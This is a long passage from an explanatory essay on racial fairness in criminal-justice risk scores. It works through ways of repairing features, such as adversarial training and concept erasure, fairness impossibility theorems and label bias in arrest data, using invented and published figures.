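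The AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, and COMPAS itself had an AUC of 0.70. The table shows how errors changed, where people were flagged if their predicted risk was above 50 percent.

| | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, among those flagged | 71% | 75% | 67% | 63% |
| Not rearrested, among those not flagged | 64% | 63% | 68% | 71% |
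| Flagged, among those not rearrested | 24% | 18% | 13% | 22% |
| Correct predictions | 67% | 67% | 68% | 68% |

These rates imply that the model flagged about 41 percent of Black people and 24 percent of white people before the adjustment, and roughly 35 percent of each after it. The share of correct predictions stayed the same, but the difference in false-positive rates between the two groups shrank from 11 points to 4 and reversed direction. The false-positive rate also rose for Hispanic people, from 12 to 19 percent.

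The repair was an improvement by ProPublica's standard, which compares false positives, but it made things worse by Northpointe's, which compares rearrest rates among people rated high-risk. The difference in those rates grew from 4 points to 12.

Johndrow and Lum reject both standards here, because both treat rearrest as a fair measure of reoffending. Police may be more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, and nobody knows by how much. Without good evidence, they argue, a modeller should assume that reoffending doesn't differ by race. They also assume that rearrest is an unbiased measure among people of the same race. But if reoffending does differ by race, the adjusted scores will be systematically too low for one group and too high for another.

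A court could get equal rates more simply by flagging the same share of each race. Johndrow and Lum defend the adjustment because an agency could give the adjusted data to several organisations, and any model built from it would meet the same standard. This depends on getting the adjustment right, and the two warn against automating it because a poor model of one feature can leave traces of race in the data. Their own checks covered pairs of variables, so they could have missed traces that appear only in combinations of three or more.

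### Training against an adversary

With many features, a modeller can train a neural network to do the repair. The network turns each person's features into a new set of numbers, called a representation, that is meant to keep useful information and lose information about race. In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict race from the representation, while the first network learns to make that harder:

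Loss = error in predicting the outcome − λ × adversary's error in predicting race

Training adjusts the first network to minimise this loss. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding race and less on predicting the outcome. The modeller needs race data for training, but the finished model can score people without it.

A related approach penalises predictions for being associated with race, instead of changing the representation. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, warns that this can waste the predictive power of features that are associated with a group but unrelated to the bias in past decisions. Penalising all information about race in a representation carries the same risk.

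Even when one adversary fails to predict race, another may succeed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes adversarial removal as often incomplete and sometimes unstable to train. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested how much information several earlier methods left behind, including one based on adversarial training. They used social media posts labelled as African-American or Standard American English, with dialect standing in for race. New classifiers recovered the label from the best earlier method's output with accuracy 12 or 13 points above chance.

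An audit should therefore train new classifiers to predict race from the finished representation, including types of classifier that the modeller didn't use in training. Even if they all fail, a better classifier might still be able to predict race.

### Erasing race from embeddings

Much of this work concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. A risk model that reads case notes could use embeddings as features. BERT, an older language model often used in these experiments, produces 768 numbers for each text, and any of them may carry a little information about race.

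Least-squares concept erasure, the method introduced in *LEACE* (2023), relies on a simple equivalence. A linear model can do no better than guessing a person's group if, and only if, every group has the same average on every number in the embedding. The method makes the averages equal in three steps:

1. Rescale the embeddings so that their numbers are uncorrelated and equally variable.
2. Remove the directions in which the groups' averages differ.
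3. Reverse the rescaling.

The formula is:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the embedding, μ is the average embedding, W does the rescaling and W⁺ reverses it. P picks out the directions linked to race. With two groups there is only one such direction, so nearly all of the embedding remains. This edit changes the embeddings the least of any linear edit that makes the groups' averages equal without using each person's race.

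A single feature has only one direction to remove. In the invented data, the method would therefore set everyone's record to the average, 0.55, which is the same as dropping the feature. Residualising also makes the average equal across races, but it can keep some of the record's predictive value because it uses each person's race.

In a test with short biographies, the method removed gender from BERT embeddings used to predict people's professions. Accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the model identified a profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the profession model to the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, with accuracy at 78.1 percent. Even if a linear model can't predict gender from the embeddings, a model that uses them may not be equally accurate for men and women.

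*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes that the erasure may not hold exactly for new people, because modellers estimate the averages from a sample. The paper describes a successor, SPLINCE, which also blocks linear prediction but keeps the embedding's covariance with the outcome. A nonlinear model may still recover the group after either method. *LEACE* includes a conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear model without destroying useful information, unless the modeller knows in detail how the data arose.

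More recent methods nevertheless try to block nonlinear models. Akbari and colleagues train a network to reduce a general measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion:

HSIC = (1/n²) × trace(KHLH)

K contains the similarity between each pair of people's representations, and L contains the similarity between their group labels. H subtracts averages, and n is the number of people. The measure is high when people with similar representations tend to belong to the same group. With a suitable similarity function, it is zero across the whole population only if the representation and the group are independent, so it can detect nonlinear links as well as linear ones.

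Their method, Obliviator, alternates between reducing this dependence and rearranging the representation so that useful information is easier to keep. It reduced the accuracy of several nonlinear classifiers to about chance. When the network was also given the outcome it was meant to help predict, such as whether a post was happy or sad, predictions of that outcome lost little accuracy.

Removing dialect information reduced accuracy more when the outcome was closely tied to dialect. In one version of the data, 80 percent of happy posts were in African-American English and 80 percent of sad posts were in Standard American English. A risk model has a similar problem when recorded outcomes differ by race.

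*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* describes a method that trains one network to make a representation independent of the group, and another to reconstruct the original from that representation and the group label. If the representation is fully independent of the group, no model can recover the group from it, however flexible the model is. But a modeller can only check this independence on a limited sample.

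### Correcting one feature from the others

Sharma, whose test for features that reveal small groups came up earlier, offers a repair for the features it flags. The method adds a correction to the flagged feature, calculated from a person's other features:

Adjusted feature = original feature + g(other features)

The modeller trains g to lower the highest share of group members in any region of the feature, with a penalty on large corrections. A smaller penalty allows a more thorough repair. The modeller needs race only to train g, so the finished model can score people without knowing their race.

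Sharma tested this on 2018 census data from California, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. The census category "some other race" made up about 12 percent of the data. Education was a proxy for this category because people with the least schooling were much more likely to belong to it. The model's AUC was 0.896 with education and 0.887 without it. The table gives results for one type of adjuster, a small neural network, at three settings.

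| Version of education | Highest share of the group in any region | Gain in AUC over dropping education |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Light adjustment | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Medium adjustment | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Strong adjustment | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |

The three adjustments keep between 51 and 89 percent of the accuracy that dropping education would lose. Adding enough random noise to lower the highest share to 25.6 percent keeps only about a tenth of it, so adjusting the feature is clearly better than adding noise. However, dropping education would lose only about one hundredth of a point of AUC.

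The repair also has a weakness that the single-feature test can't detect. The correction can be calculated entirely from the other features, which the risk model still receives, so a flexible enough model could subtract it and recover the original education values exactly. Together, the features therefore contain as much information about race after the repair as before, and some of the accuracy Sharma's method keeps may come from undoing the repair.

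### When race is a guess

Residualising and quantile repair need each person's race at the time of scoring. A lender or court that doesn't have it could guess it from other information and apply the repair to the guess. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, report that this generally fails to equalise predictions. In their illustration, a correction based on estimated groups left the original gap in place.

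Suppose a court in the invented data can guess race only from the record itself. A defendant with a record has a 73 percent chance of being Black, and one without has a 22 percent chance. Subtracting the average record expected from those chances leaves a residual of 0.34 for everyone with a record and −0.41 for everyone without. Because the residuals still divide defendants into the same two groups, a refitted model gives the same scores as before, 82 and 11 percent, and the score gap is still 35.4 points.

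More accurate guesses of race would narrow the gap but not close it. If the court had outside information that correctly identified 90 percent of each race, with errors unrelated to people's records, residualising by guessed race would cut the gap to about 11 points. A gap would remain because some defendants' records would be compared with the other race's average.

A model can equalise its predictions without a race field if the features are rich enough, but the best way to do so still involves estimating race. Generali Lince and colleagues describe earlier work proving that the most accurate such rule depends on a person's predicted outcome and how strongly their features point to one group or the other. The rule's corrections are set to balance out across the true groups, without assuming that each guess about race is correct.

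Their own method lets a modeller accept some remaining difference between the groups' predictions in exchange for accuracy. The choice of measure for that difference affects whose predictions change and by how much. Penalising the distance between the groups' predictions moves nearly everyone's prediction part of the way towards a match. Penalising the share of people whose predictions have no match in the other group fully aligns the predictions that need only a small change and leaves the rest alone.

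## Why differing base rates limit every repair

Among the 100 invented defendants, every repair that closed the score gap also made the predictions much worse. Mayson's argument in *Bias In, Bias Out* implies that better features or cleverer ways of adjusting them would not have avoided this tradeoff, because the gap comes from the event the model predicts.

### Prediction as a mirror

Mayson compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. Anyone who predicts from records assumes that the future will resemble the past unless something intervenes. If the records show more arrests among Black people than among white people, an accurate model will predict more arrests for Black people. Mayson expects the features that help predict arrest to correlate with race because arrest does. She concludes that limiting the features is futile as long as the predicted event correlates with race. A modeller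 can break the link between the scores and race only by making the model worse at predicting.

Mayson's argument also applies to judges who predict without a model. They rely on many of the same facts, such as criminal history, so their predictions also project the past forward. But judges are less consistent than a model, and nobody can inspect their reasoning as they could a formula. In Mayson's view, a court that rejects risk models still bases its predictions on the past, but makes that harder to see.

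Where race only weakly predicts the event, a feature uncorrelated with race could in theory predict the event almost perfectly, so one step in this argument is too strong. Fully accurate scores must differ by race when base rates do, but making them equal may lose a little accuracy or a lot. Several mathematical results show what the size of the loss depends on.

### Calibrated scores and the base-rate gap

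If a score is calibrated within groups, the base rates completely determine the score gap. Suppose 40 Black defendants have a score of 87.5 percent. Calibration means that 35 of them miss court, and 40 scores of 0.875 also add up to 35. The same holds at every other score, so the scores in each group add up to the number of its members who miss court. Dividing by the size of the group gives:

Average score in a group = the group's base rate

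Score gap = difference in base rates

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves, as a step towards a larger theorem, that when a score is calibrated within groups, each group's average score equals its base rate. In the invented data, the base rates are 80 percent for Black defendants and 20 percent for white defendants, so every such score has a 60-point gap between the group averages. A race-aware model that gives each combination of race and record its own rate has this gap, and so does a crude score that ignores records and gives every defendant their group's base rate. Adding or dropping features changes who gets high scores, but it can't change the group averages while the score remains calibrated within groups.

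A race-blind model can have a smaller gap because it isn't calibrated within groups. The record-only model's average score is about 12 points too low for Black defendants and 12 points too high for white defendants. In a linear model, the gap is:

Race-blind gap = base-rate gap − γ × (1 − share of the variation in race that the features account for)

As before, γ is the weight that race gets when the model includes it. In the example, γ is 33 points and the record accounts for 25 percent of the variation in race, so leaving race out takes about 25 points off the 60-point gap. In Yang and Dobbie's New York data, leaving race out reduces the gap from about 6 points to 2.4, so more than half of it is gone before the modeller attempts any further repair. The gap shrinks because the model underestimates the risk of the group with the higher base rate.

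Leaving race out can also widen the gap. If Black people are less risky than white people with the same features, γ is negative, and the race-blind gap is larger than the base-rate gap. This probably happens with PATTERN's general score for men, since Black men were less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score. Adding race to such a model would both narrow the gap and improve accuracy, as Mayson says of her New Orleans example. Differing base rates don't prevent a modeller from removing this excess.

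### Error rates and base rates

Base rates also constrain the mistakes that a court makes when it turns scores into decisions. Chouldechova's identity, from *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects the two:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, p is the group's base rate, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the event. In the formula, p and FNR determine how many people the court flags correctly, and PPV determines how many wrong flags there are for each correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people without the event gives FPR.

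The table checks the identity on the rule that flags every defendant with a record.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 4 | 0.25 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.143 | 0.5 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.875 | 1 |
| False-positive rate (product of the three) | 50% | 12.5% |

If flagged defendants of both races were equally likely to miss court, and the rule failed to flag the same share of missed hearings for each race, only the first row would differ. The false-positive rate would then be 16 times as high for Black defendants.

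The difference is much smaller in the COMPAS data from Broward County, where 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were rearrested. If PPV and false-negative rates were equal for both groups, those base rates would make the Black false-positive rate 1.6 times the white one. The actual rates were 45 and 23 percent, a ratio of about 2, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72 percent of the Black defendants who were later rearrested and only 52 percent of the white ones. Base rates therefore explain much of the disparity that ProPublica found, but the cut-off also matters.

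A court can still have equal error rates across races if it accepts that flagged defendants of different races will have different chances of missing court. In the invented data, the rule that equalizes error rates with the fewest mistakes treats Black defendants as before. It flags seven in eight white defendants with a record and 45 percent of white defendants without one, none of whom miss court. The rule makes about 31 mistakes instead of 15, and all the extra mistakes involve white defendants. A flagged Black defendant has an 87.5 percent chance of missing court, compared with 30 percent for a flagged white defendant.

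Equal error rates don't mean equal numbers of errors, either. Mayson illustrates this with juvenile records in which 14 percent of Black juveniles and 4 percent of white juveniles were rearrested for violence. A tool with a false-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-negative rate of 80 percent for both groups would make 198 mistakes per 1,000 Black juveniles and 128 per 1,000 white juveniles. The difference is mostly because the Black juveniles had more rearrests for the tool to miss.

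Berk and colleagues also show that correcting one imbalance can create another. In their invented parole figures, men fail more often than women, and predictions of success were wrong more often for men. They adjusted the men's model until those predictions were wrong 40 percent of the time, the same as for women. But this cut the men's false-negative rate to 20 percent, while the women's stayed at 40 percent.

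Kleinberg and colleagues' main theorem extends the conflict from decisions to scores. They consider three requirements:

1. The score is calibrated within groups.
2. People who have the event get the same average score in each group.
3. People who don't have the event get the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts everyone's outcome perfectly. To see why, let y be the average score of people who have the event and x the average score of people who don't. Calibration makes the overall average equal the base rate:

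(1 − p)x + py = p, so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If two groups have the same x and y but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. The proof covers models that use race, models that assign some scores at random, and a judge's estimates.

In the invented data, the race-aware model is calibrated within groups but badly fails the other two requirements. Among defendants who turn up for court, the average score is 69 percent for Black defendants and 8 percent for white defendants. Under the record-only model, the averages are 46 and 20 percent.

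### Flagging the same share of each race

The conflicts so far arise from wanting several things at once. A court could give up calibration and equal error rates and ask only for demographic parity in its decisions. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if the court flags the same share of each race:

Error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ difference in base rates

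The error rate is the share of a group for whom the decision is wrong. Suppose the court flags 30 percent of each group in the example. Since 80 percent of Black defendants miss court, at least 50 percent of that group must miss court without being flagged. Since 20 percent of white defendants miss court, at least 10 percent of that group must be flagged but turn up. The two error rates add up to at least 60 percentage points, which is the difference in base rates. Changing the share flagged in both groups can move errors from one group to the other, but as long as that share is the same for both, the total can't fall below 60.

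If the court must flag equal shares of Black and white defendants, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 67.5 percent. The court reaches that minimum by flagging all 15 white defendants with a record and 15 randomly chosen from the 40 Black defendants with a record, which gives error rates of 10 percent for white defendants and 57.5 percent for Black defendants. The race-blind rule that flags everyone with a record has error rates of 10 and 20 percent, for a total of 30. The court also has to know each defendant's race to reach 67.5 percent. If it knows only the record, it can flag equal shares only by ignoring the record, and the error rates then add up to 100 percent.

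At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the base-rate difference or more, which is 30 percent here. The court could split the errors evenly by flagging 57 percent of each group, but it would then be wrong about 37 percent of each.

These limits apply to any treatment of the features, including representations trained to hide race from an adversary. When base rates differ, even a court that knew exactly who would miss a hearing would have to make deliberate mistakes to flag equal shares of each racial group. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that requiring the same overall error rate for each group, instead of equal shares flagged, doesn't rule out a perfect model.

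If the court accepts a difference of 20 points in the shares flagged, the minimum sum of the error rates falls from 60 percent to 40. Zhao and Gordon also prove limits for representations that hide race only partly, and conclude that approximate parity reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

The limit gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes, so overall accuracy can be high even when the model makes many errors in the smaller group. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population and the model is wrong about 60 percent of its members, those errors add only 3 percentage points to the overall error rate.

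### The least squared error that parity can cost

There is also an exact formula for the cost of making whole distributions of scores equal. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, start from the most accurate race-aware scores and find the smallest increase in squared error that demographic parity requires:

Added error = minimum over ν of Σ (group's share of the population) × W²(group's scores, ν)

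Here ν is the distribution of scores that both groups will end up with. W², the squared Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average squared change that turns one distribution into another. The mathematics of moving distributions at the lowest cost is called optimal transport. With two groups, the formula becomes:

Added error = π(1 − π) × average over percentiles of (Black score − white score)²

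π is the share of people who are Black, and the formula compares the scores at the same percentile of each group. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) describes the result as an equality between the added error and the unfairness of the original model. The further apart the two groups' scores are, the more it costs to make them match.

To get the best parity score, a modeller applies a version of Feldman and colleagues' quantile repair to the final scores instead of the features. Each person gets the average of the two groups' scores at their percentile within their own group, weighted by each group's share of the population. Like the feature repair, this requires knowing each person's race when scoring them. The modeller needs recorded outcomes to build the original model, but not to calculate the adjustment.

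The table applies the method to the race-aware scores in the invented data.

| Position within own race | Black score | White score | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Next 50% | 87.5% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Highest 30% | 87.5% | 66.7% | 77.1% |

The average squared difference between the second and third columns is 0.446. Half the defendants are Black, so the added error is 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) times this, or 0.111. The race-aware model has a Brier score of 0.102, so the lowest Brier score possible under parity is 0.214.

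Chzhen and colleagues' theorem assumes that scores vary continuously, with no large group tied. The 40 Black defendants with a record all have the same score, so a lottery has to determine which get 77.1 percent and which get 43.8 percent. For real data, Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random amount to each score.

Parity reduces accuracy even more if the court doesn't use race when scoring. The score can then depend only on the record, and everyone must have the same chance of each score, so the best option is to give everyone 50 percent. Generali Lince and colleagues treat both cases in one framework, with the loss of accuracy under race-aware scoring as a special case.

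The next table compares the example's repairs.

| Method | Uses race when scoring | Score gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race-aware model | Yes | 60.0 points | 0.102 |
| Race omitted | No | 35.4 points | 0.126 |
| Minorities-as-whites | No | 33.3 points | 0.144 |
| Colorblinding | No | 27.0 points | 0.133 |
| Discrimination-free, even mix | No | 26.0 points | 0.136 |
| Residualising | Yes | 0 | 0.196 |
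| Best parity score | Yes | 0 | 0.214 |
| Randomly adjusted record, averaged | Yes | 0 | 0.221 |
| Record dropped | No | 0 | 0.250 |

A smaller gap doesn't always mean a worse Brier score. Minorities-as-whites has both a wider gap and a higher error than colorblinding. Residualising has a lower error than the best parity score because it equalises only the averages, not the whole distributions.

A modeller who starts with the race-aware scores and cares only about the averages can narrow the gap at a minimum cost of:

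Added error = π(1 − π) × (base-rate gap − remaining gap)²

The method that raises the Brier score least subtracts a fixed amount from every Black defendant's score and adds a fixed amount to every white defendant's. In the example, closing the 60-point gap this way adds 0.09 to the Brier score, but halving it adds 0.0225. Removing the first half of the gap adds a third as much as removing the second, because the increase is proportional to the square of the reduction in the gap.

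### When base rates are close

The invented base rates differ by 60 points, far more than most real ones. In the New York data, they are about 16 and 10 percent, so Zhao and Gordon's limit requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 6 percent. In Broward County, the minimum is 12 percent. Real models already make many more mistakes than that. Johndrow and Lum's model of rearrest in Broward County was wrong about roughly a third of each race, both before and after they adjusted the features. Its two error rates added up to about 65 percent, so the limit left plenty of room to make the scores more equal without making more mistakes.

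The minimum increase in squared error is also small. Making the average scores equal in New York would add about 0.0007 to the Brier score, roughly half a percent of the score of about 0.125 from predicting the overall base rate for everyone. In Broward County, the increase would be at most 0.0036, whatever the racial mix. Matching the full distributions could increase the error more, and the losses that researchers have measured also depend on how courts use the scores. But when base rates differ only slightly, a modeller doesn't have to choose between equal averages and a useful model.

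Small differences in base rates can still lead to large relative differences in false-positive rates. In New York, p/(1 − p), where p is the share who miss court, is 0.19 for Black men and 0.11 for white men. If flagged men of each race were equally likely to miss court, and the model failed to flag the same share of those who did, the Black false-positive rate would be 1.7 times the white one. The disparity may therefore look serious as a ratio but small as a count of additional mistakes.

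The relevant base rates are those of the people the model scores. Mayson calculates that in 2017 the national arrest rate for Black people was at least twice the white rate for nearly every type of crime. Among defendants in Broward County, who had all been arrested already, the Black rearrest rate was only 1.3 times the white rate. Using national arrest rates would greatly exaggerate the limits that differing base rates place on a tool for scoring defendants.

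Close base rates also make it easier to nearly equalize several measures at once. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that their three requirements can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The first condition does not require an unusually accurate model. Suppose scores in New York were calibrated within groups, and Black and white men who missed court had the same average score, 20 percent. Among men who turned up, the average would then be about 15 percent for Black men and 9 percent for white men. The third requirement, that these two averages be equal, would fail by only about 6 points.

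Some forms of equality can be achieved at the same time even when base rates are far apart. Mayson wants people with the same risk to get the same score whatever their race, and each score to mean the same average risk for every race. She also wants the model to rank people equally well within each race, as measured by AUC. The race-aware model meets the first two requirements in the invented data, but its AUC is 0.69 for Black defendants and 0.94 for white defendants. A modeller would need better information about Black defendants to meet the third.

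### Whether the gap is fair

None of these theorems implies that the remaining gap is just. They take the recorded outcome as given and measure what is lost when predictions depart from it. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, some of the accuracy that a repair loses is accuracy in predicting police decisions. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one definition over another.

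Mayson argues that to treat people equally, an institution has to decide what makes two people alike for the purpose at hand, which for a risk estimate is their risk. A tool that calls a white defendant with a 20 percent risk high-risk and a Black defendant with the same risk low-risk is ranking people within their race instead of measuring their risk. Her further objection to equal error rates is that they group people by what they later do, which nobody knows at the time of scoring.

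This argument is persuasive about how to estimate risk, but it doesn't settle how a court should use the estimate. Mayson acknowledges that someone might think it unjust for the state to detain people because of risks that past oppression helped create. Such a person could reasonably accept more mistakes in return for more equal detention. Mayson would rather they argue openly against predicting crime than change the tool until its scores no longer measure risk.

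### Responding to risk with support

If the gap can't close without a loss of accuracy, the remaining option is to change what a high score leads to. Mayson proposes that the usual response to risk should be support instead of restraint. A person with a high score might get help with housing, work or drug treatment, or with restoring a suspended driving licence. A false positive would then give someone help they didn't need, instead of locking them up for something they weren't going to do. She also suggests using models to find places that need investment in schools and jobs, which could eventually reduce the difference in base rates.

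She cites several programmes that already work this way. A federal court programme in Philadelphia, where she once volunteered, accepts people leaving prison who have a medium or high risk of violent crime. Judges ask them what they need, and a team helps them find homes and jobs, clear old arrests from their records and deal with traffic fines. Over eleven years, 15 percent of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8 percent of similar people who didn't take part. But people who enrol may be more motivated than those who don't, so the programme may explain only part of the difference.

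New York City's Supervised Release programme offers social services and court reminders to defendants who would otherwise have stayed in jail before trial. In the third quarter of 2018, court appearance rates across the boroughs ranged from 85 to 92 percent, and at least 90 percent of participants in each borough avoided a new felony arrest. There is no comparison group, so we can't tell from these figures how much the support contributed. Mayson herself says there is very little evidence about which interventions reduce serious crime by individuals, and that the evidence for electronic monitoring is also weak.

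Mayson considers the objection that her reasoning would rule out punishment altogether, since disadvantage contributes to past crimes as well as future ones. She replies that punishment can have other purposes, such as expressing condemnation, while managing risk is justified only by its results. She accepts another objection, that some people are too dangerous for support to be enough, and would still allow restraint, including detention, for a few people who pose an acute threat.

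Institutions may also fail to provide the support. Mayson gives the example of focused deterrence, a policing strategy meant to help the people most likely to be involved in violence while threatening them with harsher punishment for new offences. In practice, she writes, the help tends to be neglected. A score introduced to find people who need support could likewise become another reason to watch them.

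Even reliable support wouldn't remove the imbalance in errors. If a high score led to help, false negatives would become the more harmful mistake, and COMPAS missed 48 percent of the white defendants who were later rearrested and 28 percent of the Black ones. White defendants who would go on to be rearrested would therefore go without help more often. Going without help is probably less harmful than wrongful detention, but a court would still have to decide whether it was acceptable. And if the court used predicted risk to choose the few people it detained, differing base rates would limit its choices as before.

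## Checking whether the recorded base rates are true

Mayson's argument and the theorems behind it take the base rates in official files as given. If one group's failures are more likely to be recorded than another's, part of the gap in base rates is a recording error, and correcting it could improve predictions. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how accurate the files are.

A recorded outcome has label bias when it differs systematically from the outcome of interest. Most criminal justice tools are exposed to it because they are meant to predict crime but learn from arrests. Mayson cites FBI figures for 2017 in which arrests resolved only 45.6 percent of violent offences and 17.6 percent of property offences. These missed offences distort the comparison between races if police miss a larger share of one race's offences than the other's. If the share were the same, arrest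 rates would be too low for both races, but the ratio between them would be correct.

### Ten false entries

Suppose ten of the Black defendants the court marked absent in the invented data had in fact turned up, and all ten have a criminal record. The table uses models trained on the court's files to compare those files with what really happened.

| | According to the files | In reality |
|---|---|---|
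| Black defendants who miss court | 80% | 60% |
| White defendants who miss court | 20% | 20% |
| Difference in base rates | 60 points | 40 points |
| Brier score, race-aware model | 0.102 | 0.177 |
| Brier score, race omitted | 0.126 | 0.190 |
| Brier score, colorblinding | 0.133 | 0.182 |

Ten false entries account for a third of the recorded gap in base rates. Colorblinding predicts the recorded outcomes slightly worse than simply omitting race does, but it predicts the true outcomes better because it lowers the scores of people with a record, which were too high. Equalising average scores, starting from accurate ones, also raises the Brier score by at least 0.04 under the true base rates, compared with 0.09 under the recorded ones. If 30 entries were false instead of ten, the true base rates would be equal.

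Checking calibration against the files wouldn't reveal the mistake. The race-aware model's score of 87.5 percent for the 40 Black defendants with a record matches the files exactly, but only 25 of them, or 62.5 percent, actually missed court. New cases would seem to confirm the score as long as the court kept making the same mistake.

Error rates calculated from the files are misleading too. According to the files, flagging everyone with a record gives a false-positive rate of 50 percent for Black defendants. In reality, 20 Black defendants turned up and the rule flagged 15 of them, so the actual rate is 75 percent.

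### Arrests for drugs and minor offences

A higher arrest rate in one group can mean that its members commit the offence more often, that police catch them more often, or both. Mayson stresses that a real difference in offending would reflect segregation and poverty, not a greater inclination to crime in one race. The distinction still matters because a real difference and a recording error call for different responses.

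There is strong evidence of recording error for drugs and minor offences. Mayson writes that Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police arrest Black people for it much more often. Federal investigators found racial disparities in arrests in Baltimore and Ferguson that crime rates couldn't explain. Mayson also cites a study of young people in three cities that found large racial differences in police contact, even after accounting for the offences they admitted to.

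Some researchers have measured the behaviour itself. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes a study of drug dealing in Seattle that used surveys and street observation to estimate the racial mix of dealers. Police arrested Black dealers at a higher rate than white ones because they concentrated on certain areas. Another study used mobile phone movement to track speeding. The number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after the researchers accounted for how much people sped.

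People rarely report these offences, so the number of arrests depends heavily on where police choose to look. A tool that predicts arrest for any offence will reflect those choices.

### Arrests for violence

Skeem and Lowenkamp consider arrest for violence the least biased measure available, and give three reasons. Surveys of crime victims show about the same racial differences as arrest records, with about 60 percent of robbery victims describing their attacker as Black. People's reports of their own offenses show similar differences, especially for serious violence. When risk factors such as employment get better or worse, a person's chance of rearrest changes too.

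The victim surveys are the best of these, because they don't depend on the police. The third reason shows that arrests partly follow behaviour, but not that they follow it equally closely for both races.

Skeem and Lowenkamp's data offer some further support. Among the people they studied, who were under federal supervision, 31 percent of Black people and 24 percent of white people had a new arrest of any kind, a ratio of about 1.3. For violence the figures were 9 and 6 percent, a ratio of about 1.5. If the policing of minor offences were the main cause of the difference, the ratio should be larger for arrests of any kind than for violence. This is only suggestive, since people under federal supervision aren't typical of the population.

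*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident had one victim and one offender, each listed as Black or white. The table shows how often an incident led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
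| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, police were more likely to arrest a white offender than a Black one, the opposite of the pattern for drug arrests. Arrest records for these crimes may therefore understate the racial difference in offending.

Most of this comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in the Nashville area. Police in each place arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5 percent of those with a white one. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

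This can cause a large error in a risk model. Suppose a person in Nashville and a person in Memphis each have a 50 percent chance of committing an assault that police hear about. At those arrest rates, the person in Nashville has a 27 percent chance of being arrested and the person in Memphis has a 13 percent chance. A model that learns from arrests would rate the person in Memphis about half as risky.

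These figures leave out crimes that nobody reported. In 2019, victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police. Reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black, and most violence is between people of the same race, so more reporting may partly offset fewer arrests. This could be one reason victim surveys roughly match arrest records overall. The data also class most Hispanic people as white.

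Fogliato and colleagues then used regressions to look for a racial difference in arrests among otherwise similar incidents. The size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, changed with the victim's race, the offender's age and the mix of offenders in the area. A modeller therefore can't correct violent arrests by multiplying one group's rate by a fixed number. The match between surveys and arrests is good evidence against a large national skew towards arresting Black people for violence, but it doesn't show that arrest is an accurate measure of offending in any particular city. A tool that predicts arrest for any offence also combines errors that may run in opposite directions.

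### When a feature predicts the record but not the event

Label bias also affects which features a model should use. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information can hurt a model that learns from a biased record, though modellers often include everything they have on the assumption that it can't.

Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another, and one man from each neighbourhood was arrested twice last year. The man in the heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed about four offences, and the other man about eight. If the average is four a year everywhere, and people tend to move halfway back to the average, the first man will commit about four offences next year and the second about six. Yet the first man can expect two arrests and the second 1.5.

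Among people with the same number of past arrests, living in the heavily policed area therefore predicts more arrests and less crime. A model trained on arrests would raise the first man's score because of his address, when the address should lower his score. The model would be better without the address, even though it would then predict arrests less well.

This leads to a rule. A modeller should drop a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, its correlation with the recorded outcome and its correlation with the true outcome have opposite signs. The theorem behind the rule compares squared error on the true outcome with and without the feature:

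Added error from the feature = E[Var(Ŷ | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

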